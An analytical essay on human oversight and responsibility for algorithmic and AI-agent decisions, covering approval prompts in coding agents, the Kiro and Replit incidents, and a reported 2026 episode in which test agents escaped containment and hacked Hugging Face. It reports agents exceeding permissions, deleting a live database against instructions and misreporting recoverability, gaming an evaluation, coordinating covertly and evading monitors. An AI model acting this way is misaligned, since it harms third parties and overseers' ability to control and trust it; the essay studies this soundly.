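Green's other main criticism is that these policies make bad systems look safe and shift responsibility to junior staff. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" for a human to review.

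In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, by the chief's own account.

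That figure weakens the chief's defence, because he ran a department that used a system he knew was nearly always wrong. It may also count against the detective, since anyone who knew how often the system failed should have looked for more evidence before arresting a man. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they made the decisions about the system.

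Green's claim that human discretion does not improve outcomes is unclear without a baseline. In many of the experiments he cites, people with an algorithm's advice predict more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone, because they reject good advice and accept bad advice. An agency that was going to use the algorithm alone would therefore lose accuracy by adding a reviewer, while one whose staff previously decided unaided might still gain accuracy by adding the algorithm.

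Some decisions also require more than accuracy. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh considerations that a risk score leaves out, so a judge who disagrees with the score has not necessarily made a mistake. Green agrees that the scores are incomplete but doubts people can correct for this. In experiments, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight, often without realising it.

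### Green's alternative

Green would keep human reviewers, but he proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before it can rely on anyone to oversee it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, regardless of accuracy.

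If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination. Researchers would start with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then study the staff who would use the system. The agency would adopt the system only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that people could do the checking expected of them. It would then keep monitoring how staff used the system.

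The public or a democratically accountable body would also have to approve the agency's case. Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

This would make agency laundering harder, because the agency would have to give its reasons before anyone was harmed. A school district that wanted to fire teachers over their test-score ratings would have to defend that choice in public, and could not just say later that the program was reliable.

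Green applies a stricter test to algorithms than to people. Where the evidence is uncertain, he usually wants people to keep deciding alone, without asking for similar proof that they decide well. Yet he cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He points out that agencies can pursue reforms other than the algorithms vendors offer them, but an agency may need a decision process now. A fairer version of his proposal would have agencies compare the existing process and the new one on the same cases.

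### Tasks in which human review helps

Green himself cites the strongest counterexample to his pessimism. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm estimates the risk that a child will later be removed from home, and child welfare staff use the score when deciding which reports to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that when the tool displayed erroneous scores, staff overrode many of them. The staff probably did well because, unlike the benefits clerk, they had the report itself to consider as well as the score.

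Reviewers may also do better if they think about a case before seeing the machine's answer. Otherwise the answer can anchor their judgment and draw their attention to evidence that supports it. Asking people for a preliminary decision has improved results in some experiments, though Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less. The insurance company could show the clerk the customer's file and the payroll record and ask whether they concern the same man before it shows her the machine's recommendation.

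Sterz and colleagues also describe a method that gives people only the doubtful cases. The machine produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the machine decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer.

The evidence is mixed even for experts. Green cites a study in which an algorithm's errors made their judgements worse. But human review has worked in some places, so a company cannot excuse a useless approval step by saying that people are always bad at checking machines.

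### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who include computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists, propose that an overseer is effective when he or she meets four conditions:

1. **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
2. **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it. This does not require perfect knowledge.
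3. **Self-control.** The overseer can choose any available action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander.
4. **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Someone who also has fitting intentions is effective. An overseer who fails to prevent a harm may therefore deserve blame or may be a moral crumple zone, depending on which condition was missing:

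| What the overseer lacked | Example | Would blame be fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A factory worker presses a broken stop button | No |
| Epistemic access | The benefits clerk cannot see the payroll record | No |
| Self-control | A manager keeps a guard on duty for 24 hours and the guard falls asleep | No |
| Fitting intentions | A reviewer with time and information approves everything so as to go home early | Yes |

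People who cause their own incapacity are a problem for this account. Sterz and colleagues list being under the influence of substances as one way to lose self-control. Read literally, their definition would mean that Hart's drunken captain was not responsible for his ship's safety during the storm. The natural reply is that he was responsible earlier, when he was sober and chose to drink. The same reasoning applies to overseers who could have asked for missing information but did not bother.

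Each condition is also a matter of degree. Sterz and colleagues sensibly do not say how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. Their conditions therefore cannot settle a borderline case such as the safety driver in Tempe. Her defenders and critics could accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether a dull job left her with enough self-control.

An employer affects all four conditions, sometimes by accident. If reviewers have to file a report when they overrule the system but not when they agree with it, unsure reviewers have a reason to agree. A hiring manager who is told both to prevent unfair rejections and to invite only the highest-scoring candidates has conflicting duties. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research about job design, suggests that more satisfying work could also make fitting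 intentions more likely.

### What the 2026 frameworks change

Sterz and colleagues describe what one overseer needs. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, extend this to the organisation. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a company cannot show effective oversight merely by naming an overseer.

They also argue that oversight often has to happen at several levels. In the benefits case, a clerk might correct a wrong match before the payments stop, which they call real-time oversight. An analyst who reviewed six months of decisions might find that most wrong matches involve common surnames and have the software changed, which they call systemic oversight. A compliance officer would check that the company was meeting its legal and contractual obligations and could require changes if it was not.

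The clerk sees one customer at a time, so even if she catches a wrong match, she cannot tell whether it is a rare accident or part of a pattern. Finding patterns is the analyst's job, and if the company has nobody doing it, the company is responsible for that gap even if every clerk is careless.

Adding levels of oversight also adds people who can assume that someone else is checking. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be spread too thinly between two official overseers. They tried the framework in four fields and report that it helped to clarify who was responsible for what. But these exercises described oversight and did not measure whether the framework reduced harm.

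Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents require a further change in oversight. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Reviewing every action would take up the time the agent was meant to save, but if she only looked at overall patterns later, she might discover too late that it had revealed unpublished work. They propose that she set rules, values and limits in advance, including conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her, and afterwards inspect what it did and revise the rules.

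This shifts much of her control to before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues argue that she should then have to answer for the results even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This resembles accountability rather than blame. A colleague whose secret the agent leaked could demand an explanation from her, and her explanation might show that she had been careful.

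The proposal could itself create a moral crumple zone. A person who writes rules for an agent may not understand how it will interpret them, and cannot retrain it if it does not follow them. Baum and colleagues recognise that she may have only an illusion of control. They also distinguish her failure to write good rules from the agent's failure to follow them, which helps to identify who is responsible for what. If her rules were clear and the agent broke them, its developer would have more to answer for.

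### Measuring the reviewer's influence

None of these frameworks puts a number on a reviewer's influence. The engineers Douer and Meyer, in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), proposed one. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *X* is the final decision and *p(x)* is the probability of each possible result, the entropy of *X* is:

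H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose that a machine makes a recommendation, *Y*, and a person makes the final decision. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about the final decision once the recommendation is known. Douer and Meyer define the human's share of causal responsibility as:

Human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The human's share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the decision, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the decision is unrelated to the recommendation. This is a simplified version of the general formula, which also includes the machine's measurements and analysis and covers systems in which the human does not make the final decision.

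For an invented example, imagine a system that labels half of all cases "safe" and half "unsafe". A reviewer normally accepts the label but reverses it at random in 5 per cent of cases of each kind. The final decisions are still evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the label, the reviewer has a 95 per cent chance of accepting it and a 5 per cent chance of reversing it:

H(X|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29

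Dividing by 1 leaves the reviewer with a share of about 0.29. Changing the rate of reversal gives these results:

| Labels the reviewer reverses | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The share measures a reviewer's influence, not the quality of her decisions, because the calculation does not depend on whether a case was actually safe. As the last two rows show, a reviewer who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets the maximum score, although her decisions are worthless. One who reverses every label gets 0, because anyone who knows the label can always predict her decision.

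The reviewer's share also depends on how often the system gives each label. If the system labelled only 1 per cent of cases "unsafe" and she still reversed a random 1 per cent of the cases under each label, her share would rise from 0.08 to about 0.58, and half of the final "unsafe" decisions would come from her reversals.

Douer and Meyer applied their model to a simplified autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The human operator has independent information and can always overrule the machine. They assumed the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and, in the basic case, gives each kind of mistake the same weight as the machine's designers did.

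In the paper's main example, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. The operator has complete authority, but a rational person with much poorer information than the machine will nearly always follow it. A government can therefore promise that a human makes every final decision even if the human hardly affects the results.

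The human share is higher if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. With a machine three times as good as the operator, a large enough disagreement raises the human share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. An operator who is much more worried than the designers about killing a civilian will follow the machine less often, even when the machine is more accurate.

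Douer and Meyer designed the measure to compare systems before anyone uses them. It describes average influence over many cases and assumes that the people and the system do not change over time. It cannot show whether a particular person could have prevented a particular accident. A safety driver who almost never touches the controls has little average influence over where the car goes, but may still have been able to brake before a crash.

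A careful reviewer can also get a low score. If she and an accurate machine examine a case independently, they will usually agree, so she will seem to have contributed almost nothing. But she may be the only person who would notice if the machine began to fail.

The insurance company could therefore raise its clerks' score by telling them to reject one recommendation in twenty at random, which would not help any customer. To find out whether the clerks help, it would have to compare how many payments it wrongly stops with and without them. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt a system.

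## Human approval as a safeguard for AI agents

Green wanted agencies to test how people work with an algorithm before relying on them to oversee it. Companies that make AI agents have begun to publish some evidence of this kind. Most of it concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. An agent with enough access to repair a database can also delete it, so developers often have the agent ask a person for approval before it acts.

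### What the user sees

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its original default settings required the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks less often because it works in a "sandbox", a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands freely. According to OpenAI, Codex must ask before it leaves the sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set, and the user can approve either that one action or every action of that type for the rest of the session.

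A user can read a command correctly and still not know what it will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal records. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That command might look fine in an approval request, so the user would have to look up whose job it was to answer well.

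Anthropic estimates that these requests require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Checking 100 requests for two minutes each would take a programmer three hours and twenty minutes. Checking each for five seconds would take about eight minutes, but five seconds is too short to find out who owns a job.

The problem gets worse when one person runs several agents. If each agent asks a question every ten minutes, someone with ten agents gets one every minute, each about a different task. Agents can also hand work to other agents. Anthropic points out that the second agent receives its instructions from the first as if they came from the user, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic's own system therefore checks the work when one agent delegates it, while it is still possible to see whether the user asked for it.

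Even a reviewer who judged each approval request correctly would miss some harms. Baum and colleagues describe failures that emerge only across many actions, each of which may have low stakes.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) give figures for Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for Codex inside OpenAI, where a second AI system can answer approval requests instead of the user.

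| What the company measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that Claude Code users approve | 97% | Anthropic, August |
| Plans that Claude Code users reject | 39% | Anthropic, August |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission requests switched off | 25% | Anthropic, August |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, newer users | about 20% | Anthropic, February |
| Sessions with full automatic approval, users with 750 sessions behind them | over 40% | Anthropic, February |
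| Codex requests that the automatic reviewer approves | about 99% | Trębacz and colleagues, April |

People may approve 97 per cent of requests because nearly all of them are harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 would have interrupted the user, of which the automatic reviewer refused seven. A person who read all 720 requests carefully and refused the same seven would have approved about 99 per cent, almost the same rate as someone who approved everything without looking.

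The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a task, and users reject more than a third of these plans. Users can evidently disagree with the agent when it asks about the task as a whole, which they understand better than anyone. Some of these rejections probably reflect taste, though, and do not show that users would notice a danger.

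Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of these rules nearly as permissive as having no check. Trębacz and colleagues found very broad rules among a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI too. People at an AI company presumably know the risks better than most, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason for such rules.

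Anthropic draws a more hopeful conclusion from how often users interrupt Claude Code. New users interrupt it in about 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the work it does between the user's messages), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. The company infers that experienced users have switched from approving each step to actively monitoring the work, and argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

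The evidence for this is mixed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These interruptions suggest that users were paying attention, but not necessarily to danger. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and has time to act before the harm is done, for example before an agent deletes a database.

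Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest (87 per cent). Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see what checks its customers carried out elsewhere. The 73 per cent figure also does not measure how many of the people involved could have recognised a mistake.

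### Planting a dangerous command

To find out what people catch when they review permission requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Early in a session about 17 per cent refused, but after 50 or more requests about 5 per cent did. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

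The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own data at stake, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong. People who click through requests quickly also reach the fiftieth request sooner, which may explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default, which it did for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Still, the test measures how often people catch requests they should refuse, which approval rates cannot show, and a catch rate this low would be worrying even if real users did three times as well.

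Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose the mode, and cautious people may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

The automatic check can also fail. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that it is better than constant requests for approval, but stresses that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. An earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving some commands, and that it does not guarantee security.

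Auto mode also changes who has to explain a harmful command. A developer can point to the user's approval if the user allowed the command. When the developer's own classifier allows it under a setting the user never chose, the user may still have given the agent too much access, but the developer has to account for the failed check.

Anthropic has shown that people review commands poorly, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use). This recommendation makes sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate each one. If the changes arrive among a hundred routine requests, the user will be responsible for the most dangerous decisions under the conditions in which the testers did worst.

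### Kiro and the "user error"

In December 2025, a coding agent was involved in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the *Financial Times* article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided that the best solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

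Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said this could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

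Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, because the agent could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's account had not been able to. But on the newspaper's account, the deletion also depended on the agent's choice, so "not AI" is at best a partial explanation.

The term "user error" also leaves the user unclear, because Amazon did not say who had misconfigured the role. Amazon itself built Kiro, employed the engineer and ran the system that failed. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed approval from a second person, which such changes normally require. The company had also set a target for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

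The engineer may have been careless. One senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". But if staff could foresee the outages, so could the company, and it could have required peer review for access to production systems beforehand, as it later did.

The case is only a partial moral crumple zone, since Amazon named no one and there is no public evidence that it punished anyone. But Amazon's explanation protected the product's reputation. An insurer that uses someone else's software can gain by blaming the machine, but Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had good reason to blame the tool's user. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Kiro puts developers in control".

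A similar dispute followed in March 2026, over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. In its published correction, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", presumably because the wiki could have misled a human reader too. But it also acknowledged that its systems had allowed "user error to have broader impact than it should have". This explanation was better than the one Amazon gave for Kiro because it included a problem that only the company could fix.

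### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a tool that builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it when its agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, and that Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. On SaaStr, the site of the business community he founded, he wrote that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

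The agent then produced a message calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Like Grok's "apology", this was generated text, not a statement by the company. It was also an unreliable source about the incident, since the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he later did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. News reports described him as accepting fault. He did not do so outright in the posts they quoted, but he treated the deletion as a product failure and did not blame the customer.

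Lemkin had given an experimental agent access to real data, and he later asked himself whether that was "our fault". But he had not realised that the version he was testing and the live version shared one database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time. The company began to separate these environments automatically and started work on a mode that would let users plan changes without putting their software at risk.

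Lemkin's demand for approval was only an instruction to the agent, which could still act before he answered. He was therefore responsible for a decision he never got to make. Separating the databases protects a user even if the agent ignores its instructions. Amazon's peer review is weaker in this respect, because it depends on a second person who may be as hurried as the first.

The companies' circumstances may explain their different responses as much as their principles do. Replit was dealing with Lemkin, a paying customer who had plainly refused permission and was describing the incident in public. Blaming him would have looked absurd and might have frightened other customers away. Amazon was talking about an unnamed employee who had let the agent proceed.

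### Doctors and targeting officers

Human approval has higher stakes in medicine. Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024) warned in a British medical journal that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, absorbing legal liability for a system's mistakes as a heat sink absorbs heat. A clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation has made the final decision and is an obvious person to sue, while a claim against the software's developer may be harder to bring. Their warning is a legal argument and does not establish how often courts have treated clinicians this way. Whether the blame would be fair depends partly on the employer. Gaube and colleagues give the example of AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans, and they include allocating time to review its output among the organisation's responsibilities. If a hospital uses the system to get through more scans per hour, its radiologists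 may not have the time they need to disagree with it.

In a 2024 investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine, an anonymous intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to verify targets independently. This one account doesn't establish how long other officers took. If it is accurate, though, the check could catch only the crudest mistakes, such as a phone that had passed to a woman. An officer could not determine in 20 seconds whether a man was a militant, but the approval would make it appear that a person had judged him to be one.

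### The case for asking

Human approval stops some harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment, 143 people refused a dangerous command, which is far better than having no checks. The case for adding human approval to an automatic check looks much weaker. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

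But the experiment probably understates what people can add, because the testers were working on somebody else's project. Real users know what they want, which is what the automatic check is worst at judging. When Anthropic examined the harmful actions that its earlier classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the classifier wrongly treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history, an error the user could easily have corrected.

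Approval requests can also teach people what an agent is doing. A beginner who approves each step for a week may learn which commands change files and which only read them. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is consistent with this, although people who interrupt often may just be more likely to keep using the product.

The moral argument for approval is that people should control their own systems. If a programmer understands that a command will erase her own files and approves it anyway, the agent's developer has no obvious right to overrule her, and she cannot fairly blame the developer afterwards. This argument is strong when the person approving owns what is at risk and understands the request. It does not apply to a customer whose benefits stop because a clerk clicked "approve", since the customer never agreed to anything. It also does not apply to an employee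 who approves actions on a system when other people control its permissions, deadlines and staffing.

Approval probably works best for a small number of questions that depend on what the user wants or has the right to decide. Technical limits and automatic checks can handle most of the rest. An agent that asks once whether to delete the shared copy of a project is more likely to get a careful answer than one that has already asked about 80 harmless commands.

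### Is an approval step a safeguard?

The answers to these questions would help an investigator tell whether an approval step protects anyone or mainly provides someone to blame:

1. Does the action wait for an answer? An instruction to ask first, like Lemkin's, is not enough if the agent can act without asking.
2. Can the reviewer see what the action will affect and whether anyone can undo it? A command with an unfamiliar job number gives her little to judge.
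3. How long does a proper check take, and how long does she have? The organisation should count all the requests she receives, including those from other agents.
4. What does it cost her to refuse, compared with approving? The cost may be a missed deadline as well as extra paperwork.
5. Has anyone planted harmful requests to see how many reviewers catch? The test should use the people who do the job, at their usual pace and late in the day as well as early.
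6. Could the organisation have made the harm impossible? If it could have separated two databases or narrowed an agent's permissions, the reviewer should not have been the main protection.
7. When she approves something harmful, what does the organisation investigate? If it examines her click but not the permissions, the workload and the wording of the request, it will probably put another person in the same position.

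## Who was held responsible for the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had asked for this, and no reviewer had approved it. OpenAI had trained the agents, set up the test and run it on its own computers, so it was the developer, deployer and operator. OpenAI and the people suing it still disagree about whether the main cause was the models' behavior or the company's decisions.

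### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. For the test, it had also switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another on an internal service for downloading software. They also found a way through that service to the internet, where they looked for material about the test. They used login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on dozens of its servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents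 Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to tests of this kind.

About 700 agents took part in the incident, according to METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that reviewed it. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* repeats their figure.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an answer was found, which OpenAI's version did not. METR likewise concluded that the agents were trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal answers.

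Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found out that the agents were its own, after they had taken over part of its research network and set off an alert there. It told the public the following day.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been behaving in similar ways since May. The dates below come from its August post and accompanying technical report.

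| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software service | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and began fixing the weaknesses they knew about |
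| 7–8 July | Found a new way to the internet | OpenAI had just resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents communicating. But on 27 June the on-call staff had already linked the activity to agents using the service as a message board. Someone at OpenAI knew about each warning sign, but the people who decided to resume the tests apparently did not know about all of them.

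This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. If one team sees agents reaching the internet and does not tell the team that restarts the test, each team may have a partial excuse. The company's excuse is much weaker, because it decides what each team must tell the others.

OpenAI's decision to resume the tests is the hardest to defend. Two days earlier, responders had found that someone or something had administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI can fairly say that nobody there knew about the second weakness, but it was testing the agents' ability to find weaknesses, and they had just found one in the system meant to contain them.

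The break-in does not fit Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap well. OpenAI probably could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it had enough warning to know that the agents might get out again. It could have kept the tests off until it understood how they got out the first time.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's first accounts focused on what the models were trying to do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July that the company attributed the incident to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was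 "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

OpenAI wrote much more about its own failings in the August post. It said that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed. It admitted that its monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out before they act, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used this same incident to improve the monitors.

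The post also calls the incident evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". As far as anyone has shown, no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. But people at OpenAI had directed the agents to attack software. They had also trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had given it tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on their message board.

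In its post, OpenAI uses the word "responsible" for the model behind most of the attack and for the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July, but not for itself. The word is purely causal when applied to the model, as it was when Hart's sea captain called the storms responsible. OpenAI accepts that it failed in particular ways, which matters more than whether it used the word, but it never states plainly that it was to blame.

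Fortune (2026) reported that METR and Redwood's analysis was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own was 37. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which included the break-in but not the sightings in May, the advice on 27 June or the outage. They also focused mainly on how the models behaved. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to learn why managers did not act earlier.

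### The nonprofit's lawsuit

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST wrote in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and its Unfair Competition Law, and has asked the court to bar the company from causing unauthorised access to other people's computers.

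Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's argument that OpenAI was "both the developer and deployer" of the AI. It also reports that the nonprofit, LASST, relies on a new California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The rest of the case still has to be proved. LASST accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" entering Hugging Face's systems, but it is hard to say who knew. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but a court may not treat model-generated text as the company's knowledge. LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI says nobody there knew about the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, so the claim about employees may depend on the earlier warnings.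 Those warnings are good evidence of carelessness, but it is less clear whether they show that somebody deliberately avoided learning the truth.

LASST also has to explain why it can sue, since the agents did not break into its systems. It says the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. If the court rejects that argument, the case could end without a decision on who was responsible for the attack. OpenAI told ABC News that the Hugging Face break-in was "a serious incident" but that the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

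LASST also objects to the advice OpenAI gave in a letter with other technology leaders, which urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. LASST called it unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the harms of its own unsafe decisions. The advice is sensible, since other people will soon have models that can carry out similar attacks, but it is less persuasive from a company whose own agents had just carried one out.

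### California's lawsuit

A coalition of 15 states had already begun to press OpenAI to account for the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which is misleading because the company was testing it internally.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in the same court as LASST. He argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). In a statement, Bonta blamed a company culture that he said put growth and speed ahead of safety.

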